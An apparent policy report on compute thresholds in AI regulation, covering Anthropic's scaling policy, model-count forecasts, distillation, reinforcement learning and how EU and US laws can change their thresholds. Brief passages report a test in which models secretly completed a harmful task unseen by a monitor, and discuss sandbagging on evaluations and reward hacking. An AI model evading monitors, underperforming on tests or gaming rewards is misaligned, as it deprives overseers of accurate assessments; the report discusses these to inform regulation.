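Thorough testing takes time, so developers don't give every model the same tests. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model met that standard if automated tests in risky areas showed an improvement equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Otherwise the policy required no further testing, though a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could still order it.

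A fourfold rise in effective compute means the improvement a developer would get from four times as much training compute with the old methods. A model trained with twice the compute, using methods twice as efficient, would therefore need full tests, even though a regulator counting FLOPs would see only a doubling. Each new model was compared with the last fully tested one, so small steps added up. If two successive models each doubled effective compute, the second would reach the fourfold mark.

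Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, fell below both parts of the test when compared with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic noted in the system card, which reports the model's tests, that the policy required no new evaluations, but it ran some automated ones voluntarily.

Anthropic's current policy replaces the fourfold rule with a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly released models and some internal ones. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so the company has more discretion than before.

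A model's rank among its developer's other models still affects how closely the developer examines it, and rank tends to follow size. Anthropic's treatment of three models released in September and October 2026 shows how:

| Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | New weapons (CB-2) | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as crossed, by comparison with earlier models | Not crossed; tests included work by human experts | Filters for known weapons, plus limits on biology research |
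| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as crossed; results from three automated tests | Not crossed, largely by comparison with Opus 5.5 | The same filters as Claude Opus 5, without the broader limits |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model | Treated as crossed; automated tests only | Not crossed, largely by comparison with more capable models | The same filters as Claude Opus 5, without the broader limits |

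Anthropic says that it used only automated tests to check Haiku 5.5's weapons knowledge because the model is not at the frontier. This reasoning has some merit, since if the most capable model can't replace a weapons specialist, a weaker one probably can't either. For some dangers, the weaker model does seem safer. One test measured whether a model could secretly complete a harmful task when an automated monitor couldn't see its reasoning. Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 49 percent.

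But a model that is less capable overall can still be better at a particular task. Haiku 5.5 did better than both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It had trouble using those predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic's conclusion may well be right. A small model trained mainly for biology could be a more serious exception, and comparing general ability would be a poor way to find it.

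### What the tests catch, and how they can fail

Haiku 5.5 is also the best evidence for capability thresholds. Anthropic markets it as a small, fast model for jobs such as summarizing documents, yet gives it the filters it once reserved for its leading models. That decision did not depend on the model's training compute, which its public summary doesn't list. Capability tests can also reveal abilities gained through distillation or fine-tuning that a compute count mostly misses. The EU can similarly use its legal power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP, but somebody first has to discover what those models can do.

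Finding out whether a model needs full safeguards can be expensive. A computer can grade answers to factual questions, but judging whether a model could replace a leading weapons scientist takes people with similar expertise. In a review of the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR stressed that the finding depends heavily on evaluations run by people. A firm that spent $1.3 million on compute might struggle to pay for such evaluations, so a law that required them of every developer would impose the burden that size exemptions are meant to avoid.

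The results of even well-funded tests can be disputed. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its February log of changes to the policy that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, and that this took more subjective judgment than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July. The July revision specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace of progress stayed constant. A developer that redefines a threshold as its models get closer to it may be correcting a bad definition or avoiding an inconvenient result, and outsiders will have trouble telling which.

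The log also records mistakes in the first year of testing. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step, so they could have understated the model's abilities. Anthropic thought the risk of a large error was low.

A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which is called "sandbagging". OpenAI is studying this risk but does not yet count it as a tracked category. Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If a model detected a test and underperformed, a low score would no longer show that it lacked the ability. Counting compute avoids this problem because a model's behavior in a test can't change how much compute was used to train it.

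The decision also involves a conflict of interest, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and their company earns money from releasing models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided an outside check by running its own tests of Opus 5.5's research ability, and Anthropic says the results agreed with its own conclusion. But the policy guarantees a full external review only when a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out information that matters to the assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, can also ask for one.

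The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 safeguards, but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was "breaking down". His criticism is that a company can reach the right answer on one model with a method that is likely to fail on a later one.

### Companies can loosen their own rules

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a promise that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security before that security was in place, Anthropic would pause training until it was. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this promise.

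The current version commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead of all its competitors with a "highly capable" model, meaning one above the AI research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic found that none of the models it had released by October 2026 was above the threshold. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

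Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. This could be true, but every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it nobody pauses. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models. It adds that they should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, so it wants a size exemption of its own. (A later section covers its proposals for legislation.)

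The new policy added public risk reports and a published list of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the goals are not hard commitments.

OpenAI loosened its safety framework earlier, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also removed mass persuasion from the risks the framework covers, and would handle it through its usage rules and other policies instead.

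Anthropic's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. The company addresses its duties under laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so loosening the voluntary policy does not by itself change the plan the state requires it to follow.

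## Why does a fixed compute number stop matching the risk?

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy as its models change, but the compute threshold in a law stays the same until a lawmaker or regulator amends it. Developers use more compute each year, so the threshold covers more models, including many that are no longer near the frontier. They also learn to get more ability from the same compute, so a dangerous ability that once required a model above the threshold can later appear in one below it. Raising the threshold would address the first problem but worsen the second.

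### More models above the same threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a total of 350 million times over 13 years, which works out at about 4.5 times a year. If a developer's largest run grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is:

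t = log 10 ÷ log g

A company that has just reached the EU's threshold would reach California's, which is ten times higher, in about 1.4 years if its training compute grows fivefold a year, or about 1.7 years if it grows fourfold.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute available for all AI work. Records of models released between 2017 and 2023 implied growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate forecast, based on the supply of chips and the share used for AI, implied 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a median of 4.1, and acknowledged that this weighting was subjective.

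They then assumed that developers would use 40 percent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for users.

Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90 percent of the total, and models in the next tenfold band used most of the rest. Kumar and Manning assumed that similar proportions would continue, and filled each band with simulated models until its compute ran out. The result depends heavily on the largest run's share of the year's training compute, because there is room for at most two runs that each use half of it, but 20 that each use 5 percent. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

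| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

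The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. Under the fixed thresholds, the number of newly covered models grows each year. A frontier-relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run, covers 14 to 16 new models a year.

The number of models with legal duties could be lower than these forecasts because some of the models will never be available in the EU, or higher because the forecasts leave out companies that modify someone else's model. Kumar and Manning think their medians are probably too low because the database they used includes only "notable" models, such as those that are widely cited or expensive to train.

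Kumar and Manning's method reproduces the number of models above each fixed threshold from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they built the method with data from those years. Later counts are a better test. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 in June 2025 was consistent with the forecast for the end of that year. Growth above 10^26 seems to have been slower than forecast. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reported in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 and that analysts expected about 30 by 2027, while Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2027 is 47.

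One reason may be that pretraining, the main training run on a large body of general data, stopped growing so steadily. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models was about 100 times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, but Epoch AI estimates that its pretraining used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's.

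Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve its users. Epoch's researchers expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6, once companies had built more data centers. If so, the number of models above a fixed threshold may rise in bursts, and a regulator could easily mistake a pause for the end of the trend.

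### The same ability from less compute

As algorithmic efficiency improves, reaching a given level of performance takes less compute. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much compute a model would need to reach that ability in later years if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year, two rates chosen for illustration.

| Time since the ability first appeared | Compute needed at 3× a year | Compute needed at 6× a year |
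|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The compute needed for this ability falls to 10^25 operations after about 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. By then, a model with this ability would be exempt in California, and it would soon fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk too.

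The true rate is hard to measure. Researchers have to compare the training compute of an older and a newer model with the same ability, but developers usually keep the compute secret and two models rarely have the same strengths. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball says that a model from Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, outperformed the year-old original version of GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. That would mean one-eighteenth of the compute only if both models used every parameter for every token and trained on the same amount of data, so the real saving is unknown.

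Past rates of efficiency gain may also be a poor guide to future ones. In November 2026, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If algorithmic efficiency were improving twice as quickly, a threefold annual gain would become ninefold, and the compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in little more than a year. But METR assessed development as a whole, and Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speedup came from more efficient training.

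As training runs grow and methods improve, models exempt under a fixed threshold can fall far behind the frontier and still be more capable than the most advanced model that existed when the law passed. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the size of the largest training run at the time. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, it reaches 2.5 × 10^27 operations after two years, and a model just below the threshold uses only about one twenty-fifth as much compute. But if efficiency also triples each year, that model can do what would have taken about 9 × 10^26 operations when the law passed.

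Whether such a model should be exempt depends on why its abilities were dangerous when they were new. If defenders can use frontier models to find and fix security flaws, a hacking tool that is two years behind may do little damage. But expert help with a biological weapon could be just as dangerous two years later, because a better chatbot doesn't by itself produce vaccines or protective equipment.

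### Distillation

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could use distillation to avoid the EU's threshold. The company trains a "teacher" model with more than 10^25 FLOP and never offers it in the EU. It then uses the teacher to train a "student" that is nearly as capable but needs less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and sells only the student there. Harned notes that the EU could still classify the student as a systemic risk on other grounds, but regulators would first have to notice what it can do.

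Companies have a commercial reason to do this even where no threshold applies, because small models are cheaper to run. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024) cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model it had announced but not released. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic was using Opus to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers. At the time, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

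In the earlier example of a firm with a 32-billion-parameter model, a 405-billion-parameter teacher model generated a trillion tokens of the training data. The firm's total came to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the firm also had to count the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher, its total would be about 4.1 × 10^25, more than four times the EU threshold.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's compute "upstream of the final system". This rule would make distillation much less useful for avoiding a threshold when one company trains both models. It would work less well if the student learned from a competitor's model, since the student's developer probably wouldn't know how much compute the competitor had used. The rule could also put a whole family of small models with the same teacher above the threshold, including models too weak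 to be dangerous. The paper suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families instead of individual models, although its reason is that closely related models often behave alike.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published figures on how much this can add. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, gives these numbers for four OpenAI models:

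| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index developed by Epoch AI. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text after pretraining but had a lower final score than o1 or o3. Kaplan found the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in how well they predicted text after pretraining.

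Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed an industry-wide limit on pretraining loss to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without supervision. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that it could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed scoring system can teach a model to get high scores instead of doing what its developers want.

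His figures are stronger evidence against a threshold that counts only pretraining compute than against the thresholds in current laws. The EU counts all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, and California includes compute used for later changes to a model, so both should cover reinforcement learning. But models with the same total compute can now have very different abilities, depending on how developers divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The figures also weaken Heim and Koessler's case for counting only the main training run, which rested partly on how little compute developers then used for fine-tuning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft depended on the belief that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities, and that recent events had undermined that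 belief.

### Extra computation at use

A model can also do better without any more training compute if its user lets it reason for longer, try a problem many times or work with software tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU's threshold, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none of them bases a duty on the compute a model uses when answering. It suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at the first attempt may take only 10^24 in one that can use enough compute when answering. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the saving would vary by task.

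For a single problem, the extra computation is small. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to produce a token. If a user has it attempt a problem 10,000 times, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, the total is:

(1.4 × 10^11) × 10^4 × 10^4 = 1.4 × 10^19 operations

That is about 1/450,000 of the compute used to train the model, and one H100 chip running at half its peak speed could do it in about eight hours. Giving every customer 10,000 attempts would be expensive for a company, but a criminal might need to solve only one problem.

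Repeated attempts help most when the user can recognize a correct answer. A hacker can run each piece of attack code and see whether it works. Someone designing a biological weapon has no equally quick test, so 10,000 proposed designs might be of little use.

A regulator would struggle to set a threshold that includes the computation users need to run a model. The developer has to know before training ends whether the model is covered, but users don't decide how much computation to use until months later. If the model is open-weight, they can run it on their own machines, and the developer won't know how much they use.

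Users can also combine models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers had six openly available models improve on one another's answers. Together they beat GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions, although each was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The test approximates which answers people would prefer, so the result is weak evidence of whether combining models also makes them more dangerous.

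### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan gave the same figure that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that some used far less compute. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI systems took over more of the research.

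If McCandlish is right, the 10^26 threshold excludes some of the world's most capable models. A single model above the threshold would bring Anthropic under California's law, but the company would still not have to publish reports on its models below 10^26 or report safety incidents that involved only those models. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had already left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. The EU's lower threshold may well cover many of the same models.

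Anthropic didn't list the models covered by its disclosure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude Opus 5.5 is one of them. It also didn't explain how it counted training compute. If a model was distilled from a much larger, unreleased one, including the larger model's training could move the total from below 10^26 operations to above it. Developers usually keep these figures secret, so outsiders have little to check the claim against.

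Anthropic had incentives both for and against claiming that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the claim would appeal to investors. But McCandlish said that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, and he used it to support a lower threshold that could bring more of the company's own models under regulation.

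The claim is also consistent with an earlier statement. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Those models could have been several times bigger and still have used less than 10^26 FLOP.

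McCandlish believes that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. This is a problem for any forecast of how many models will exceed a threshold, including Kumar and Manning's, because these forecasts use databases in which many of the training figures are outside estimates. David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for the leading models may still be right for other developers.

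### Is a poor filter better than none?

In 2024, Sara Hooker criticized the use of compute as a measure of risk. As Ansari summarizes her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. She also objects that thresholds ignore improvements made when a model is in use. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 adds evidence for her argument as it applies to capability, at least for pretraining compute.

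Ball objected that a compute threshold gives AI companies another reason to reduce compute, a cost they would try to cut even if no law mentioned it. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though some American banking rules depend on their size. He also expected bad results whether or not lawmakers raised the threshold. If they kept raising it to match the frontier, it would cover only the largest companies, which already tested their models, while smaller companies would reach the same abilities without regulation. If they left it at 10^26, it would eventually cover much of the industry at great expense.

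The second outcome has been slow to arrive, since only a handful of models had exceeded 10^26 by July 2026. Companies try to save compute, but they often use what they save to train a better model, which is one reason training runs have grown so much. Ball is more persuasive about dangerous abilities spreading to smaller models. His case against regulation also relied on the absence of obvious harm from advanced AI in 2024, which is a weaker argument now that OpenAI has classified one of its models as having Critical cybersecurity abilities. A law could still be useful even though large companies already test their models, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened their voluntary commitments.

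van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, raises a different objection, that serious harm can come from systems that need very little compute. The Dutch tax agency used a simple algorithm to look for benefits fraud, and it wrongly flagged many people from minorities and low-income families, some of whom lost their children or killed themselves. No plausible compute threshold would have covered that algorithm. Her example is a good reason to regulate how governments and companies use AI, but it doesn't settle whether a threshold is a sensible way to choose which general-purpose models to test for catastrophic abilities.

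The main reply to these critics is that regulators still need a way to choose which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from 2024, argues that without a threshold they would have to require expensive tests of every new model. Start-ups would suffer most, and thousands of the tests would be on models very unlikely to be dangerous. Other filters, such as the number of users, predict a model's ability less well than compute does.

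Transformer suggested setting a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below the amount then expected for GPT-5, testing the models above it, and raising it if they turned out to be safe. This approach depends heavily on the largest models also being the most capable. A regulator who expected GPT-5 to need 10^27 FLOP and set the threshold just below that would probably have missed GPT-5.

Transformer's article anticipated part of this problem and proposed counting reinforcement learning and the computation used to run the model, or also covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 would have done. The second proposal would cover a distilled or unusually efficient model, but its developer would have to run at least some tests to find out whether it was covered. Ansari criticizes thresholds but still considers them useful for initial screening.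 A threshold does seem better than no filter for choosing which models to test first, but falling below it is now weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Raise, lower or replace

The right fix for an outdated threshold depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to detect abilities that no model has had before, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, because models well behind the frontier are unlikely to show anything new. Erben and colleagues, cited by Ansari, recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Raising it also keeps the regulator's workload manageable. But raising it too far would exempt frontier models, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10^26 might already exclude some of them.

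A threshold meant to cover a particular danger wherever it appears, such as expert help with biological weapons, has to fall as methods improve. At the illustrative rates above, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to between about 5 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 after three years. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of that size costs between roughly $300,000 and $3 million. Many small companies could afford that, so the threshold would no longer exempt them. Applying a lower threshold only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes with 10^25, would spare small companies but leave their models unexamined.

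Lawmakers could instead replace compute with measures that track risk more directly. Kaplan favors a combination of capability scores measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working within the companies, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. These would capture much of the capability that distillation and reinforcement learning add, although computation during use could still raise a model's capability above its test results. They would also cost far more per model than counting operations, so a regulator would still need a cheap way to decide which developers must pay for them.

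## Who can move the line, and by what procedure?

Whether a government raises, lowers or replaces an outdated threshold depends partly on who has the authority to do it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. Under a bill before Congress, a federal official could raise a national threshold but never lower it. A 2026 executive order leaves the choice to the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), who uses a classified threshold.

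| Law or proposal | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Notice before a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | Usually up to three months |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with a board's approval | Up or down on paper, mostly up in practice | No fixed period in the threshold clause |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | Up or down | The time it takes to pass a bill |
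| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | The legislatures, which wrote the numbers into the statutes | Up or down | The time it takes to pass a bill |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A new Commerce Department official | Up only | At least 180 days |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director | Up or down | None required |

### The EU's procedure for changing the number

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold and requires the Commission to update it when necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which amends less essential parts of a law without sending the whole law back to legislators.

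Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts chosen by the member states, adopts the delegated act, and sends it to Parliament and to the Council, where national governments vote. Either body can block the act within three months, or extend that period by another three, but neither can amend it. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time.

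The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, as long as the change keeps it in line with the state of the art. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes larger training runs affordable. Hardware may carry more weight, because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones of the day. But Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure about Claude's training compute is a reason not to raise the threshold too far.

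The Commission can also use a delegated act to supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators. This could let it rely less on compute without waiting for a new law.

Developers would probably hear about a change well before it took effect. The Commission normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public comment, and the objection period follows adoption. But the AI Act doesn't guarantee newly covered developers any further time to prepare.

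The consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original 10^25 figure, so the Commission had not changed the number in almost two years.

The Commission can more easily change the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which matters more to small firms. It set that threshold in its own guidelines, so it can revise the number without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. It raised the figure tenfold between the consultation draft and the final version in 2025. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a developer could argue that the Act itself requires a different test.

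### Moving one model across the EU line

The Commission can also change an individual model's status without changing the threshold, either by designating the model or by accepting the provider's rebuttal.

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven kinds of evidence for designation:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use
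- the types of input and output the model handles
- its abilities, including benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users

The Annex doesn't weight its criteria, so a small model with dangerous abilities could in principle qualify even if its figures on the first three were modest. Parliament and the Council don't vote on individual designations, but they can object if the Commission changes the list of criteria, because that also takes a delegated act.

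The Commission's main difficulty is finding out which small models are dangerous. The firm in the earlier example does not have to report that its 32-billion-parameter model can help with biological weapons. But it must keep technical documentation, including information about testing, which the AI Office can ask to see. If the model were free and open-source, the firm would not have to keep this documentation, but outside researchers could download the model and test it themselves.

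The Commission can probably keep a large model under the systemic-risk duties more easily than it can bring a small one under them, because the provider has to supply the evidence for a rebuttal, while the Commission has to build the case for a designation.

It is unclear whether the Commission had designated any smaller model, or accepted any rebuttal, by December 2026. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually appear there.

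### California's abandoned plan for an agency to decide

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let California change its compute thresholds without a new law. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue new thresholds for training a model from scratch and for fine-tuning an existing model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

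The agency would have needed the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. Members would have been barred from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

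The agency had to consider how much compute developers had used to train covered models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to consider federal thresholds and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The agency would have learned little about small models from the compute figures, because exempt models were not "covered models". It would have had to learn about a dangerous exempt model in some other way.

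The bill did not stop the agency from lowering the compute threshold, but doing so would have had little effect, because a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, and the agency could not change that figure. At the 2024 prices used earlier, a run just above a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have cost about $51 million and would still have been exempt. Raising the compute threshold would have exempted more models immediately.

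The agency would have had more room to tighten the rule for fine-tuning, which combined a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations with a cost of more than $10 million. At the same prices, $10 million bought about 10^25 operations, so the agency could have cut the compute threshold to about a third of its original level before the spending test kept further cuts from having any effect.

### SB 53's yearly advice

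SB 53 leaves the decision to the legislature. Each year, the California Department of Technology must study recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The legislature can ignore the recommendations. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust definitions, but the legislature removed that power.

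The clause came a few months after a state-commissioned report called for more flexible thresholds in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the report recommended considering a model's capabilities and effects, such as its number of commercial users, as well as compute, and updating the thresholds as the technology changed.

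The department must prefer definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, which favors compute and revenue over capability tests. It must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. A new definition from Congress could therefore influence California's threshold even if federal law didn't override it.

The department must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This requirement could be a reason to lower the threshold if, as Anthropic says, some frontier models now take less than 10^26 operations to train. It is a poor basis for covering a cheap model that is well behind the frontier but can help someone make a biological weapon.

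In SB 53, the legislature found that if models from smaller companies or behind the frontier become dangerous, "additional legislation may be needed at that time." This finding creates no duty. The law doesn't specify how legislators would determine that new legislation was needed, and it doesn't require any agency to look for dangerous models below the threshold. It encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models, and this encouragement doesn't extend to companies that have never trained a frontier model.

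The California Department of Technology invited the public to comment on the three definitions through an online form and said it would review only comments submitted before 1 June 2026. It planned sessions on how to submit comments and said it might publish the responses with the commenters' names. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published its recommendations.

Exempt developers in California should get plenty of warning before the statute changes. The department would recommend a change, a legislator would introduce a bill, and both houses would have to pass it before the governor could sign it. California laws passed in the ordinary way usually take effect the following January, as SB 53 did. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could start proposing bills on 7 December 2026, including bills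 based on the broader AI safety recommendations that Newsom released in November.

Outside experts also still see California's definition of covered companies as an open question. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists it among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also wrote the 10^26 operations and $500 million figures into their statutes, so changing them takes another statute unless legislators have given an agency the power to do so. In Mondaq's account of the Illinois law, the state's Emergency Management Agency runs the incident reporting system and the attorney general seeks penalties, but neither has a role in setting the threshold.

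Change can be quick even when it requires a statute. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it the following March. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, gives large developers more time to prepare. They don't have to publish safety plans or undergo yearly audits until January 2028. A later law that lowered the threshold might not include a similar delay.

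The laws will probably reach more models even if the legislatures do nothing. Mondaq cites a projection that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 by 2030.

### A federal threshold that can only rise

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would set a national threshold at 10^26 operations. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026.

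All developers with a model above the threshold would have to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. The bill would add heavier duties for two groups of larger companies, based on their finances over the previous 36 months:

| Group | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developers | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety plan, yearly audit and registration |
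| Very large frontier developers | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

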